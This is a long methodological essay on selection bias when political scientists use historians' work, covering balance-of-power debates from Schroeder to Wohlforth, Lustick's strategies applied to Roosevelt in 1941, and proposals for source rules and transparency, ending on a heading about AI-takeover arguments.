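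The Elmans also argued that Waltz did not expect balancing every time. In a system with several great powers, states may leave the job of resisting a threat to someone else, which theorists call *buck-passing*, or let an ally drag them into a war, which they call *chain-ganging*. Failures to balance properly before 1914 and 1939 could therefore be consistent with his theory. Occasional failures caused by domestic politics could be too. Schroeder attributed England's entry into the Nine Years' War of 1688–97 to domestic politics. The Elmans agreed but did not think one such case mattered much.

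The same four episodes come out differently depending on who classifies them:

| Episode | By the side a state took | By Schroeder's reading | By the Elmans' broad neorealism |
|---|---|---|---|
| England fights Louis XIV, 1702 | Balancing | Seeking trade and empire | Consistent |
| Small German states appeal to law, 1785 | No balancing | Transcending | Consistent |
| Smaller powers side with Russia after it defeats Sweden | Bandwagoning | Bandwagoning for a share of Sweden's empire | Consistent |
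| Britain keeps out of European affairs after 1850 | No balancing | Withdrawing from Europe | Consistent |

Schroeder replied that the Elmans had claimed every tenable position for neorealism, which meant historical evidence could not refute it and made it useless to historians. He argued that the word "state" simply means something that looks after itself, so finding states that do so proves nothing. He described neorealism with the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's verdict on a bad theory, "Not even wrong", and said he would "declare victory and go home".

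He overstated this. The Elmans had said it would count against them if states regularly chose policies that made them less secure than some available alternative, or if domestic pressures outweighed foreign ones in most cases. Neither is impossible by definition, but both are much harder to check than whether a state joined a coalition, because a historian would have to estimate what would have happened under a policy that nobody tried.

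The Elmans never consulted rival historians of 1785 or 1702. They took Schroeder's narrative as given, cited it by page and relabelled its contents. This quickly showed how much depends on definitions, but it left his choice of sources untested. Schroeder mentioned that several historians had written to him about the article and none had criticized its interpretations, "though this is quite possible".

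### How much should a theory fit?

Long before Schroeder wrote, Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a theory is a simplified construction that never matches reality. Its assumptions are neither true nor false, and scholars should judge it by how well it predicts. The Elmans used this argument against Schroeder's complaint that neorealism gets statesmen's motives wrong. Economists keep the theory of the firm even though some companies fail to maximize profits, and by the same reasoning a theory of balancing can hold even if ministers were thinking about sugar islands rather than the balance of power.

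That is a good defence of Waltz's assumptions but not of his predictions, and the Elmans admitted that the rarity of balancing counted against one of those predictions. Waltz's supporters have a better reply, that he was mainly predicting an outcome. He expected balances of power to form and re-form, but did not claim that most states would balance. On that reading, the Napoleonic wars support him. Most of the continental powers spent most of those years at peace with France or allied to it, and France still failed to keep its empire.

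Waltz also proposed testing the theory on hard cases, where states had strong domestic reasons not to behave as it predicts. His examples included the alliance that republican France and tsarist Russia made in the 1890s despite their hostility to each other's form of government. Choosing hard cases is a deliberate and defensible kind of selection. The two governments would hardly have allied without some outside pressure, so the case is good evidence that such pressure exists. It cannot show how often that pressure prevails, because Waltz did not choose it as a typical case.

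Waltz's prediction about outcomes is very hard to test because it has no deadline. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, no state came close to matching the United States, and many writers thought realism was out of date. Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism After the Cold War*, accepted that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it was written for have changed, but denied that they had. He still expected other states to balance against American power, but said that theory could not predict when. His prediction could therefore be right, but no period without such balancing would be long enough to refute it.

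### Vasquez's charge

John Vasquez, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, thought that realists had been revising their theory to escape the evidence. In *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (1997), he judged those revisions by a standard from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Lakatos accepted that scientists can always save a theory by adding to it, and asked whether each addition also predicts something new that turns out to be true. A research programme is progressive if its additions do this, and degenerating if they only explain away awkward results.

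Vasquez gave four signs that a family of theories is degenerating. Theorists introduce new concepts mainly to account for contrary evidence. The revised theory points to no unexpected facts. Its new propositions, if any, have not passed a test. Over time, the family accumulates contradictory predictions, so one of them is likely to be right whatever happens. He compared this last sign to the bet "Heads, I win; tails, you lose."

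When versions of a theory make contradictory predictions, one of them is more likely to match a case by luck. Suppose that three versions each have a one-in-five chance of matching a historical result by luck, independently of the others. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − (4/5)³, or 49 per cent. Readers told only that "realism explains the case" would greatly overestimate how strongly the case supports realism.

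The *American Political Science Review* printed replies from Waltz, Walt, Schweller, the Elmans, and Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder in the same issue. Schweller's title summed up the usual defence, that newer work was "Refining, Not Refuting" Waltz. Disagreement among realists is not in itself a fault, since Walt and Schweller have different theories that can be tested separately. Vasquez's charge applies when someone switches between versions to fit the evidence and still credits realism as a whole with success.

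Christensen and Snyder's 1990 theory is a useful test of Vasquez's argument. They asked why the great powers rushed to support their allies in 1914 but left one another to deal with Hitler in the 1930s. They argued that leaders in 1914 believed attack had the advantage, so losing an ally quickly would be fatal, while leaders in the 1930s believed defence had the advantage and thought they could wait. The theory predicts when each behaviour should occur, so it does more than relabel them. But they built it around those two crises, so the crises cannot also confirm it. By Vasquez's standard it needed to succeed on other cases, and only a short period of European history is available for that.

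### Did Schroeder select too?

Schroeder's choice of cases was unusually fair in that he included the best evidence for balance-of-power theory, the wars against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, and did not fill his article with obscure episodes where the theory was bound to do badly. The Elmans praised the breadth of his cases. But he gave no rule for deciding which threats to include or how long each one lasted, so nobody can check whether another careful reader would have made the same selection. His claim that balancing was rare also depends heavily on counting small states. Hundreds of German and Italian territories could do little except hide, plead or join another state, so their failure to balance is weak evidence against a theory about great powers.

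Schroeder's definition of balancing was narrow. The Elmans quoted him as equating self-help with using a state's own power "along with that of other units" to control its opponents, which leaves out a state that rearms alone. Because he also considered motive, a state could resist the strongest power in Europe for years and still not count as balancing.

Schroeder also had a thesis of his own to support. His *Transformation* argued that the statesmen who rebuilt Europe at the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15 gave up the competitive habits of the eighteenth century and settled on shared rules. If that is right, Vienna is the outstanding example of transcending. Other specialists disagreed. In a 1992 debate in the *American Historical Review*, "Did the Vienna Settlement Rest on a Balance of Power?", the historian Enno Kraehe argued that it rested on a balance between Britain and Russia. A theorist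 who adopts Schroeder's view of 1815 therefore sides with one group of historians, just as one who cites Ludwig Dehio's account of failed bids for mastery sides with another.

The same problem affects the crisis of 1785. German nationalist historians of the nineteenth century mostly saw the Holy Roman Empire as a feeble relic that stood in Prussia's way, and in their books the small princes who appealed to its laws look naive. After 1945, historians such as Karl Otmar von Aretin described the Empire much more favourably, as a legal order that protected weak members from strong ones. Schroeder relied on this newer work. His later chapter on the early modern period, *Not even for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries*, calls Aretin's study of the Empire's last decades a classic. The publisher lists nearly ninety references for the chapter, about a third of them in German, French or Italian.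 That breadth makes it hard to accuse him of choosing a few convenient books, but a historian who reads widely can still be most persuaded by people who share his interests.

Schroeder wrote that chapter for a 2010 volume on history and neorealism, partly in answer to the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann's reported remark that Waltz's theory was a good one for the seventeenth century. Schroeder did not think the theory worked even for the period between 1648 and 1789, which seems to suit it because wars were almost constant and rulers trusted nobody. But neither he nor the Elmans had committed in advance to a way of counting episodes, so adding more of them could not settle how often states balance.

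### Counting coalitions since 1495

Jack Levy and William Thompson committed themselves to a way of counting. In their 2002 conference paper, *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, they complained that scholars had rarely if ever systematically tested the central claim of balance-of-power theory, even though the theory was already centuries old. They published the finished study in 2005.

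They began in 1495, about when the Italian wars drew the main European states into a single system, and included only the great powers. For each period they identified the strongest land power, measured its share of the great powers' military strength, and recorded whether other great powers allied against it. They found that other great powers had a strong tendency to ally against the leading state once it held about a third of the total, but were not especially likely to do so below that level.

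Levy and Thompson's result is closer to Schroeder's view than it might seem. Most of the threats that states faced between 1648 and 1945 came from rivals well below the one-third mark, and Levy and Thompson would also expect little balancing against them. They disagree with him only about the few states that came near to dominating the continent, the ones balance-of-power theorists care about most. They also left out the small states on which much of his argument rests.

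The threshold needs some caution, because when researchers find a cut-off by looking at the data, the same data will tend to make it look sharper than it is. There is only one European system to check it against, and its coalitions are not independent trials. The statesmen of 1813 knew about the alliances of their grandfathers' time, and many had studied the balance of power as a principle of policy. Some of the regularity may exist because Europeans learned to act on the theory.

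Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, then asked whether the great powers behave in the same way towards the leading naval power, which over the same five centuries was successively Portugal, the Dutch Republic, Britain and the United States. Coalitions formed against these states much less often than against the leading land power in Europe. As naval strength became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became fewer and smaller, and other powers allied with the leader more often than against it.

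Levy and Thompson argued that sea powers frighten their neighbours less because they want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. There were exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Dutch all fought Britain. But the general pattern fits Schroeder's observation that Germany did not balance against Britain after 1860, although Britain had the larger navy and empire. Levy and Thompson inferred that the lack of a coalition against the United States since the Cold War is not puzzling, because balance-of-power theory applies to continents such as Europe, not to the oceans.

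This limit is much better supported than most because Levy and Thompson base it on a comparison and give a reason for it. It would still have been more convincing if someone had stated it before 1991. They also made the theory easier to refute, as Vasquez asked of a good revision. If a state with a huge army and few ships came to dominate another continent and its neighbours did nothing to oppose it, that would count against their version. Anyone who applies the theory to a new setting, as some writers on AI do, has to decide which of the two patterns that setting resembles.

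### Outside Europe

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Europe, which is itself a selected case. In the sixteenth century, rulers in China, India and Persia had some of the largest armies in the world, but studies of "great powers" since 1495 mostly ignore them. No state in Europe managed to conquer the rest, so a theory that dominance does not last will look strong if scholars test it mainly there.

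Nine scholars tried to correct this in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), which reports on eight case studies that together cover more than two thousand years. They counted three kinds of behaviour as balancing: building up one's own strength, combining with others, and copying whatever made the leading power strong. Then they asked whether these efforts prevented one state from dominating the rest. The longer studies are in a companion book, *Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007). The table lists the book's eight subjects and outlines the outcome of each.

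| Subject | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Assyria and the Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the region until Babylon and the Medes destroyed it |
| Greek cities and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Some cities drove Persia back, while others joined it |
| Greek states and Rome | Crisis of 201–200 BCE | Greek states asked Rome for help, and Rome later ruled them |
| Rome's constitution | Roman Republic | Rome absorbed its rivals |
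| India | About 500–232 BCE | The Mauryan Empire conquered most of the subcontinent |
| China | 656–221 BCE | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | The Aztecs and Incas dominated their regions until Spain conquered them |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China predominated and most neighbours accepted it |

In most of these histories one state came to dominate. The group concluded that the histories are inconsistent with any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

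The Chinese case is perhaps the most damaging to the theory. The Warring States had ministers, large armies, ambassadors and a lively literature on strategy, so it is hard to dismiss them as too unlike European states to count. They knew that Qin was dangerous and formed several coalitions against it. But the coalitions broke up, often because Qin bribed or threatened a member, or because a member preferred to seize land from its neighbour. Qin conquered its last six rivals one after another between 230 and 221 BCE. In her chapter on the case, Victoria Tin-bor Hui argues that theorists have concentrated on what checks a would-be conqueror and neglected how it can win, for example by dividing its enemies.

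The crisis of 201–200 BCE is harder to classify. Philip V of Macedon and Antiochus III of the Seleucid Empire were expanding at the expense of weaker states. Pergamum, Rhodes and others asked Rome to intervene, and it did. These states were clearly balancing against the threat nearest to them, but within a few generations Rome controlled the whole eastern Mediterranean. A scholar could score the case as a success for the theory because the weaker states chose to balance, or as a failure because one power dominated the system a century later.

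Whether East Asia fits balance-of-power theory depends on how one describes China's neighbours. Korea and Vietnam paid formal respect to the Chinese emperor for centuries. David Kang, who wrote the chapter on the region, takes this as evidence that they accepted an unequal order and felt no need to balance. A sceptic could reply that a small state next to a very large one has little choice, and that what Schroeder would call hiding may look like acceptance in the official records of tribute missions, which are plentiful but were written to display deference.

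The eight studies by Wohlforth and colleagues are not a random sample either. Great empires leave archives, monuments and historians, so a survey of well-documented ancient systems will tend to include those that one state came to dominate. Systems that stayed divided for centuries attract less attention, and two of the eight studies concern the same winner, Rome. One state prevailed in most of the eight, but that is not a sound estimate of how often this happens. The survey can still refute a theory that says attempts at dominance fail wherever there is no world government, because several clear successes contradict it even if the sample is biased.

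Defenders can still say that the theory never covered such cases. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni criticized the survey in detail in the *European Journal of International Relations* in 2009, and the group answered her in "The Comedy of Errors?" Waltz developed the theory mainly from European history, so it is reasonable to ask whether it should apply to the Aztecs. But he presented it as a theory of any system of independent units without a government over them, and the case for that generality was always that balancing was supposedly so widespread. If the theory holds only where neighbouring states of similar strength could find each other, hold an alliance together and afford decades of war, its supporters have to specify those conditions and admit that anarchy alone does not produce balances.

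The answers so far differ in ways that follow from how each scholar chose and counted:

| Evidence | Whose behaviour | What counts as balancing | Do states balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The famous coalitions | Great powers in a few wars | Fighting the strongest state | Yes |
| Schroeder, Europe 1648–1945 | All states, small ones included | Using power with others in order to check a threat | Seldom |
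| Levy and Thompson, Europe since 1495 | Great powers | Allying against the strongest land power | Often, if it has about a third of military strength |
| Levy and Thompson, the oceans since 1495 | Great powers | Allying against the strongest sea power | Much less often |
| Wohlforth and colleagues, eight studies | Independent states and peoples | Arming, allying or copying | Sometimes, but it often fails to prevent dominance |

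Only the top row supports the theory in its simplest form, and selection is most obvious there. The other rows are compatible with one another. States behave differently depending on their size and the kind of power threatening them, and the strongest power's neighbours are most likely to combine against it when it is a land power on their own continent and already far ahead.

The political scientist Daniel Nexon reviewed four books on the subject for *World Politics* in 2009 and summarized his conclusions in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* on the blog Duck of Minerva. He thought that the stronger versions of the theory could not survive the combined arguments and evidence. A weak version might, but only if it separates the pressures Waltz described from his predictions about the system as a whole. In that version, states with no government above them feel some pressure to resist a rising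 power and often act on it. Whether enough of them do so in time depends on distance, money, geography and how well the rising power can divide them. Waltz deliberately left out most of these factors because he wanted a theory that would hold without them.

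## What can a scholar do to limit the bias?

Levy and Thompson could count coalitions because historians seldom disagree about which states allied with which. But a scholar who needs to know why a government acted has to decide which historians to believe. Lustick (1996) offers four strategies for this: "be true to your school", "explaining variance in historiography", "quasi-triangulation" and "explicit triage". Applying all four to the same episode can produce four different accounts of it.

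### Four readings of 1941

In July 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, which soon cut off most of its oil. In September he told Americans that a German submarine had fired on the destroyer *Greer* without warning. He did not mention that the ship had been following the submarine for hours and reporting its position to a British aircraft, which had dropped depth charges. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and Germany declared war four days later.

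Political scientists disagree about whether Roosevelt was trying to take the United States into World War II. *Archives and Inference* (Darnton 2018) calls the two sides "deception" and "democracy". Marc Trachtenberg and John Schuessler, on the deception side, argue that Roosevelt covertly escalated hostility with Japan and Germany to win public support for a war he thought necessary. Dan Reiter, on the democracy side, argues that Roosevelt played down possible crises in the Atlantic, tried to deter Japan and stayed within the limits set by public opinion. If a president could push a reluctant democracy into a major war and survive politically, theories in which voters restrain their leaders become harder to defend.

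Historians had disagreed about the question long before. Charles Beard, who had opposed American involvement in the war, accused Roosevelt in 1948 of manoeuvring Japan into attacking. William Langer and S. Everett Gleason, who had both worked for the government, defended his policy in *The Undeclared War* (1953). In 1979 Robert Dallek accepted that Roosevelt had misled the public about the Atlantic, but thought Roosevelt wanted to put off war with Japan.

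A scholar can "be true to your school" by picking one school of historians, explaining the choice and relying on that school throughout. She then can't switch schools when a case goes badly for her theory, and readers know whose assumptions she has taken on. But the school may be wrong. If she follows Beard, she will report that Roosevelt sought war with Japan, and if she follows Langer and Gleason, that he tried to avoid it. The strategy is weakest when the school's historians already believed the theory she wants to test. Before Pearl Harbor, Beard already suspected Roosevelt of wanting war, so his book is a poor test of the claim that presidents deceive voters into wars.

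"Explaining variance in historiography" follows Lustick's advice to study the historians themselves, by looking for a pattern in their verdicts. Beard worked mainly from the public record, including the congressional investigation of Pearl Harbor. Langer and Gleason used State Department files that few others could see, and Dallek wrote after Britain had opened its wartime cabinet minutes. If verdicts change as more documents become available, the later accounts deserve more weight, but if they follow the authors' politics, the date of an account matters less. Three books cannot separate these explanations, because their authors differed in both politics and access to documents. Even a clear pattern would not show what Roosevelt intended.

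In "quasi-triangulation", a scholar keeps only the claims that historians of opposing schools share. These historians agree that Roosevelt froze Japan's assets and that his account of the *Greer* left out important facts. They disagree about what he wanted from Japan, so the scholar omits his aims. This is a good way to establish what governments did, but it often removes the motives that a theory of war most needs.

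"Explicit triage" requires a scholar to choose the account she thinks best on each disputed point and give her reasons in the text or notes. For example, she might follow Dallek rather than Beard on Japan because Beard had no access to the files. Readers can then see her choice and object to it. She can still find good reasons for the account she already wanted, but writing them down makes weak ones easier to spot.

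| Strategy | What the scholar reports about Roosevelt and Japan |
|---|---|
| Be true to your school (Beard) | He sought the war |
| Be true to your school (Langer and Gleason) | He tried to avoid it |
| Explaining variance in historiography | Which historians think he sought it, and what they have in common |
| Quasi-triangulation | He cut off Japan's oil; his motive is unknown |
| Explicit triage (Dallek) | He probably wanted to delay it, for reasons the scholar gives |

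Quasi-triangulation looks the safest of the four, but it depends on historians reaching their conclusions separately. Suppose three historians are each right 70 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, all three agree 37 per cent of the time, and when they agree they are right 93 per cent of the time. Now suppose that on half of such questions they rely on the same document and are right or wrong together. They agree much more often, but when they do they are right only 76 per cent of the time.

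Churchill told his cabinet in August 1941 that Roosevelt had said he "would wage war, but not declare it". Historians who disagree about much else have quoted the minutes since Britain released them in 1972. Churchill may have reported the conversation accurately, but he also had good reason to reassure his colleagues that American help was coming. Ten books that quote him count as only one source for what Roosevelt said.

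The surviving documents may also give every historian the same slant. Inwood and Maxwell-Stewart (2020), in *Selection Bias and Social Science History*, write that historians and social scientists inevitably rely on unrepresentative sources, but they think careful scholars can still draw useful conclusions from them. Comparing historians cannot reveal a gap they all share, so a scholar who uses quasi-triangulation should ask what kinds of people left no papers.

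### Choosing the rules before the books

In 2002 the political scientist Cameron Thies published a practical guide for researchers in international relations who use history. He warned of two dangers, the investigator's own bias and the unwarranted selection of some sources over others. His advice is mostly what historians teach their students, which is to read competing accounts, compare documents of different origin, and ask who wrote each one and for whom. This helps a careful beginner, but a researcher who follows every step still has to judge when she has read enough, and she may think she has as soon as the sources agree with her.

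Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *The Ulysses Principle*, try to leave less to the scholar's judgement. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The scholar likewise commits to criteria for choosing among historians before the appeal of a particular book can influence her. Møller and Skaaning say this should reduce confirmation bias and "convenience sampling", which means using whatever is easiest to find.

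They propose three criteria and try them out on two recent comparative studies. One is conceptual consistency, or whether the historian means the same thing by a term as the scholar does. Another is the theoretical vantage point from which the historian wrote. The last is whether the evidence is up to date. In his post on Broadstreet, Møller turned these into a longer set of rules:

- Rely mainly on professional historians and archaeologists, not on social scientists.
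- Prefer relatively new work to relatively old work.
- Check and document that the historian's concepts match your own.
- Where possible, use specific concepts that are easy to apply, not broad composite ones.
- Give page references for specific claims about the past.

He also asks scholars to explain why they prefer one interpretation where historians disagree, and to estimate the uncertainty of their findings. The rules can conflict. An older book may define "alliance" as the scholar does while a newer one uses a broader definition, and she must then decide which rule matters more for her question.

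A scholar who looks at the books before choosing her rule still gets most of its protection if she applies the same rule to every case. In the invented example of ten wars with three accounts of each, picking at random gave support in 3.3 wars on average, and picking the account most favorable to her theory gave seven. Suppose instead that she has three defensible rules, such as preferring the newest book, the most cited or the longest, and that they always point to different accounts. If she tries all three and reports the one that gives her theory the most support across all ten wars, she can expect support in about 4.6. That is still too high, but it removes about two-thirds of the exaggeration.

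The rule in favour of newer work corrects real mistakes. Social scientists often say that King Alfonso IX of León summoned the first representative parliament in 1188. In *Reading History Forward*, Møller traces this claim to older historical work and explains why medievalists doubt it. Townspeople chosen in some way by their cities did attend, but there is no evidence that they had legal authority to commit their towns, which historians regard as the defining feature of medieval representation. Historians now date the use of such delegates at assemblies to between 1198 and 1227, under Popes Innocent III and Honorius III. The correction depends on that definition, so 1188 may still be the right answer for a scholar who only wants to know when townspeople first attended a royal assembly.

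Newer work can also be worse, as Goldhagen's was, and preferring books by historians does not always prevent the mistake of relying on such work. In 1961 A. J. P. Taylor, one of the best-known historians in Britain, argued in *The Origins of the Second World War* that Hitler had not planned the war of 1939 and that diplomatic blunders on both sides had caused it. Hugh Trevor-Roper and many other specialists objected strongly. A political scientist writing about 1939 in 1962 who wanted a recent book by a professional historian could have chosen Taylor's. To avoid the mistake, she would also have had to read his critics, as Møller and Lustick would both have advised.

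### Reading before there is a theory to test

Møller also recommends that, before applying the rules, the scholar set her hypothesis aside and read widely in what historians have written about her subject. She treats historians as a source of explanations as well as facts. Møller contrasts this with "source-mining", the historian J. H. Hexter's term for searching indexes for one narrow point. She waits until after this reading to choose a theory, decide which accounts are reliable and test the theory against new evidence.

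A scholar's main aim should be to avoid reading later conditions back into the past. Under the Ghent system, used in some countries, trade unions run the unemployment insurance. Since 1960 union membership has been higher in those countries, and many scholars inferred from this that left-wing parties had created the system. Rasmussen and Pontusson tested this inference with data going back to 1900. They found that the system did not raise membership in the earlier period, and that its supporters had mostly been social liberal parties. Social democrats usually preferred insurance run by the state. The system raised membership later, after governments increased their subsidies, and scholars had mistaken this effect for the reason it was created.

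Møller suggests that scholars avoid defining an old institution by what it later became, and consider whether the causes that created it differ from those that kept it going.

Open reading takes a great deal of time, as Møller admits. It is also hard to reconcile with the Ulysses Principle, because by the time the scholar writes down her criteria, she has read enough to know roughly which historians each criterion would favour. One solution is to read openly about some cases and apply the criteria to others she has not yet studied. Another is to have a colleague who does not know her theory choose the books using her written criteria. Both methods work better for a study of ten wars than for one that centres on 1914, which most political scientists have already read about.

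### What reviewers can check

Reviewers may not notice whether an author has followed any of this advice, because few of them know the relevant history. Møller thinks that having journals send such papers to historians would cause more problems than it solved. Historians would probably be too critical of any attempt to generalize across countries and centuries, and a historian of one school might object to any use of another school's work. Political science editors probably couldn't tell the two kinds of objection apart.

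He proposes that ordinary reviewers instead check whether the author has followed his rules on using historians, recent work and page numbers, and whether the author acknowledges different interpretations and tries to decide between them.

A failure on one of these is "a warning signal, not a red light". The reviewer asks the author to defend the reading, if necessary in an online appendix. Page numbers matter most when the author cites a minor remark from a book about something else, because readers would otherwise have to search the whole book for it.

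These checks would have exposed the thin documentation in Alexander Salter's article on medieval rulers, but they would not have settled Kreuzer's dispute with Cusack and colleagues, who mostly used respectable books but coded them differently than Kreuzer did. An author can also satisfy the third check by admitting in one sentence that historians disagree, then using the account she had already chosen.

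Møller is probably too pessimistic about historians as reviewers. An editor could send a historian only the pages on 1785 and ask whether a specialist would recognize them as a fair account of the crisis, and what the author has left out, instead of asking whether the paper deserves publication. That would take less of the historian's time than a full review, and a dislike of generalization would affect the answer much less. The historian might still belong to a rival school, but the editor could reduce that risk by asking two historians.

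### From the historians to the documents

Trachtenberg's guide, *The craft of international history* (2006), explains how to use original sources and how to analyse what historians have written. In his procedure, the scholar starts with an important history of the subject and works out its main claim, its supporting claims and the evidence for each. She then does the same with a book on the other side. Comparing the two should show her which factual questions the dispute depends on, and she takes those questions to the documents. Trachtenberg calls this finding the "architecture" of a debate.

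Trachtenberg's own example is 1941. He says that the chapter "is not a finished product" and that he left much of the scaffolding in place so that readers could see how he built the interpretation. One question is whether Roosevelt meant to cut off Japan's oil completely. This is much more manageable than the question of whether he wanted war, and documents about export licences might help to answer it. Jonathan Utley had argued in 1985 that officials below the president turned a limited freeze into a total embargo, but Trachtenberg thought that Roosevelt must have known what was happening.

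Reading historians against one another in this way guards against trusting an attractive narrative, because the scholar has to find the weakest step in each book's argument, even when she agrees with the book. But the documents can be just as hard to interpret. Two weeks before Pearl Harbor, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, recorded in his diary a discussion of how to "maneuver them into the position of firing the first shot". Beard took this as evidence of a plan to provoke Japan, but the entry also fits the reading of Roosevelt's defenders, who say the men in the room already expected Japan to attack somewhere and were worried about how to respond if it struck only British or Dutch territory.

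Darnton adds that scholars select documents as well as books. Both sides of the 1941 debate cited archives and published papers, but neither usually explained how the documents they quoted related to the many others available, which he calls the "architecture of the sources". A reader who sees ten memos that support deception cannot tell whether the author found them among twelve memos or a thousand. Roosevelt is especially hard to study because he left no presidential diary or memoir. Dallek compared studying his actions to looking into a kaleidoscope.

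For that reason Darnton doubts that releasing more documents will resolve such disputes until scholars have clearer standards for choosing documents and drawing conclusions from them. He proposes eight guidelines and reanalyses some of the documents that both sides consider critical. This is a sensible start, because neither side can say that he picked them to suit the other. But documents that have become central to an argument are probably unusual. A scholar who wanted to know how Roosevelt's advisers normally talked about Japan would do better to read everything in one file for a fixed period.

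Scholars who use such a method still have to choose between the accounts it doesn't rule out. *Pluralism in Historiography* compares rival studies of two historical episodes and attributes their conflicts partly to the selection and storytelling that any history involves. It notes that historians have neutral, almost universally accepted criteria for judging one another's work. Those criteria easily rule out a book that misdates a treaty, but they are much less help in choosing between two accurate books that emphasize different things.

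### Studying every case

Careful reading cannot correct a badly chosen set of cases. To avoid this, George and Bennett, in *The Method of Structured, Focused Comparison*, recommend that a scholar first identify the whole class of events to which her cases belong. She then writes down general questions that reflect the aim of her research and asks them of every case. They call the method "focused" because it deals only with certain aspects of each case. Alexander George had written the study of deterrence failures that Achen and Snidal criticized.

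The written questions also limit source bias a little. If one question is whether a minister mentioned fear of a rival, the scholar has to look for an answer in every case, including those where her favourite historian does not discuss it. The answers will still depend on which books and documents she uses.

Large-N qualitative analysis goes further and covers all the cases. The scholar states a rule, such as "A usually leads to B", and the mechanism that should connect them. She defines the population to which the rule applies and counts how many cases fit. She then researches each case to see whether the mechanism was at work, because the pattern alone could be a coincidence. Since she studies every case, nobody can accuse her of picking the convenient ones. The method suits rare events, such as great-power wars, for which the full list is short enough to study.

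Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) is a good example of limiting the bias by studying essentially all the relevant cases. Copeland argues that great powers become dangerous when their leaders expect to lose trade and investment, whatever the current level of trade. He examined the significant great-power crises and wars that began between 1790 and 1991, forty in total, and judged that economic interdependence had played a moderate to strong part in thirty of them.

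Copeland's list is much better than a handful of favourable examples, but every item on it is a crisis or a war. It can reveal crises that began while leaders expected trade to continue, and these count against his theory. But it omits times when leaders feared losing trade and kept the peace, so it cannot show how often such fears led to a crisis. Copeland also decided himself whether each case supported his theory.

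Dan Reiter, from the 1941 debate, had used a similar method in 1995 to ask how many wars were pre-emptive, meaning that one side attacked because it believed the other was about to. Of 67 wars, he found only three: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. He could cover so many wars because he asked one fairly simple question about each. With so few positive cases, though, the result depends heavily on how historians see each one. A reader who follows Fischer on 1914 would probably remove the First World War, cutting the number of pre-emptive wars by a third.

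A more complicated theory needs more work on each case, so scholars have to trade depth for coverage. In 2016 Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman studied more than seventy transitions to democracy, and their accounts of each typically run to no more than two pages, which leaves little room to compare historians. Norrin Ripsman's study of nine long rivalries gives three of them a chapter each and covers the other six briefly, so readers have to trust that he did not choose those three because they best fitted his theory.

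A random sample would avoid that problem, but political scientists who use this method almost never draw one. If Copeland had chosen ten of his forty crises at random, he could have spent four times as long on each. If thirty of the forty really fit his theory, more than 90% of such samples would contain between six and nine that fit. His estimate would have been less precise, but he would have had more time to find out whether historians agreed about each case. For theories that depend on motives, the extra time would often be worth the lost precision.

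### Showing the evidence to readers

In 2010 the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik proposed "active citation", in which a footnote shows what a scholar found in a source as well as where she looked. When a contested claim rests on a source, the note links to an entry that contains a short excerpt, an explanation of how it supports the claim and, if possible, a copy of the document. The Qualitative Data Repository at Syracuse University later developed this into Annotation for Transparent Inquiry, which displays the notes beside the article online. Readers can judge the interpretation without travelling to an archive or finding an out-of-print book.

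Annotation would quickly expose sources like Moore's, which contained little direct support for his claim about English landowners. Annotation is less effective against selective reading. Kreuzer could have quoted Windmuller accurately on Dutch unions in 1910 and stopped just before the sentences about their growth by 1918. Annotation also cannot show which books an author did not open, so she would have to add a short description of what she searched and which accounts she rejected.

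Many political scientists opposed making such openness compulsory. In 2012 the American Political Science Association strengthened its ethics guidance on sharing evidence and explaining how that evidence supports conclusions, under the name Data Access and Research Transparency. In 2014 the editors of more than two dozen journals agreed to require this from January 2016. Over a thousand political scientists then signed a petition for a delay. Jeffrey Isaac, who edited *Perspectives on Politics*, had declined to join the agreement.

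The critics' most serious concern was that people interviewed by researchers, particularly in dangerous countries, might suffer if their words became public. Some also thought the rules came from statistical research and suited other kinds of work poorly. Working groups set up afterwards to discuss qualitative methods concluded that what a researcher can reasonably disclose depends on the method.

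The concern for interviewees hardly applies to the ministers of 1785, or to papers already open in public archives. The stronger objections to requiring annotations in diplomatic history are copyright and labour. If an article has eighty contested claims and each annotation takes half an hour, the author needs an extra forty hours, which is harder for a scholar without research assistants than for one who has several. Requiring annotations only for the claims on which the argument depends would reduce the work. The author would then choose which claims those are, but reviewers could ask for others.

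### Who benefits from doing it properly?

Møller finds his own rules hard to follow, and he is especially tempted to write up results without the proper reservations. In his post on Broadstreet, he considers two explanations. One is that the rules may hinder more than they help, which would be a reason to drop them. The other, which he finds more disturbing, is that political scientists are not rewarded for pointing out how uncertain their historical evidence is. Reviewers and editors prefer a clear finding in a short text, and scholars learn to write that way.

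Other fields have the same problem. *Constructing our own cage* (van Zanden 2020) compares economic history with medical research, where a trial that finds a drug works is easy to publish and one that finds no effect usually isn't. Van Zanden suggests that economic historians also want to attract attention with new results. If so, a scholar who follows every rule and concludes that historians disagree too much to test the theory may do the best work on the subject and be unable to publish it.

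This makes voluntary rules less effective than they look. Careful scholars will adopt them, accept weaker conclusions and lose journal space to less careful ones. That disadvantage mostly disappears if reviewers apply the rules to everybody, which is the best argument for Møller's short list despite its limits.

In 2016 *Comparative Political Studies* published a special issue for which reviewers judged submissions with the results removed. This would be harder for diplomatic history, because a reviewer who reads a plan to study 1914 already knows that war broke out and may guess the author's findings from her earlier books. But the reviewer could still see the cases, the historians the author intends to use and her rule for choosing between them while she can still change them.

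## Are the historical cases used in arguments about AI takeover fairly chosen?

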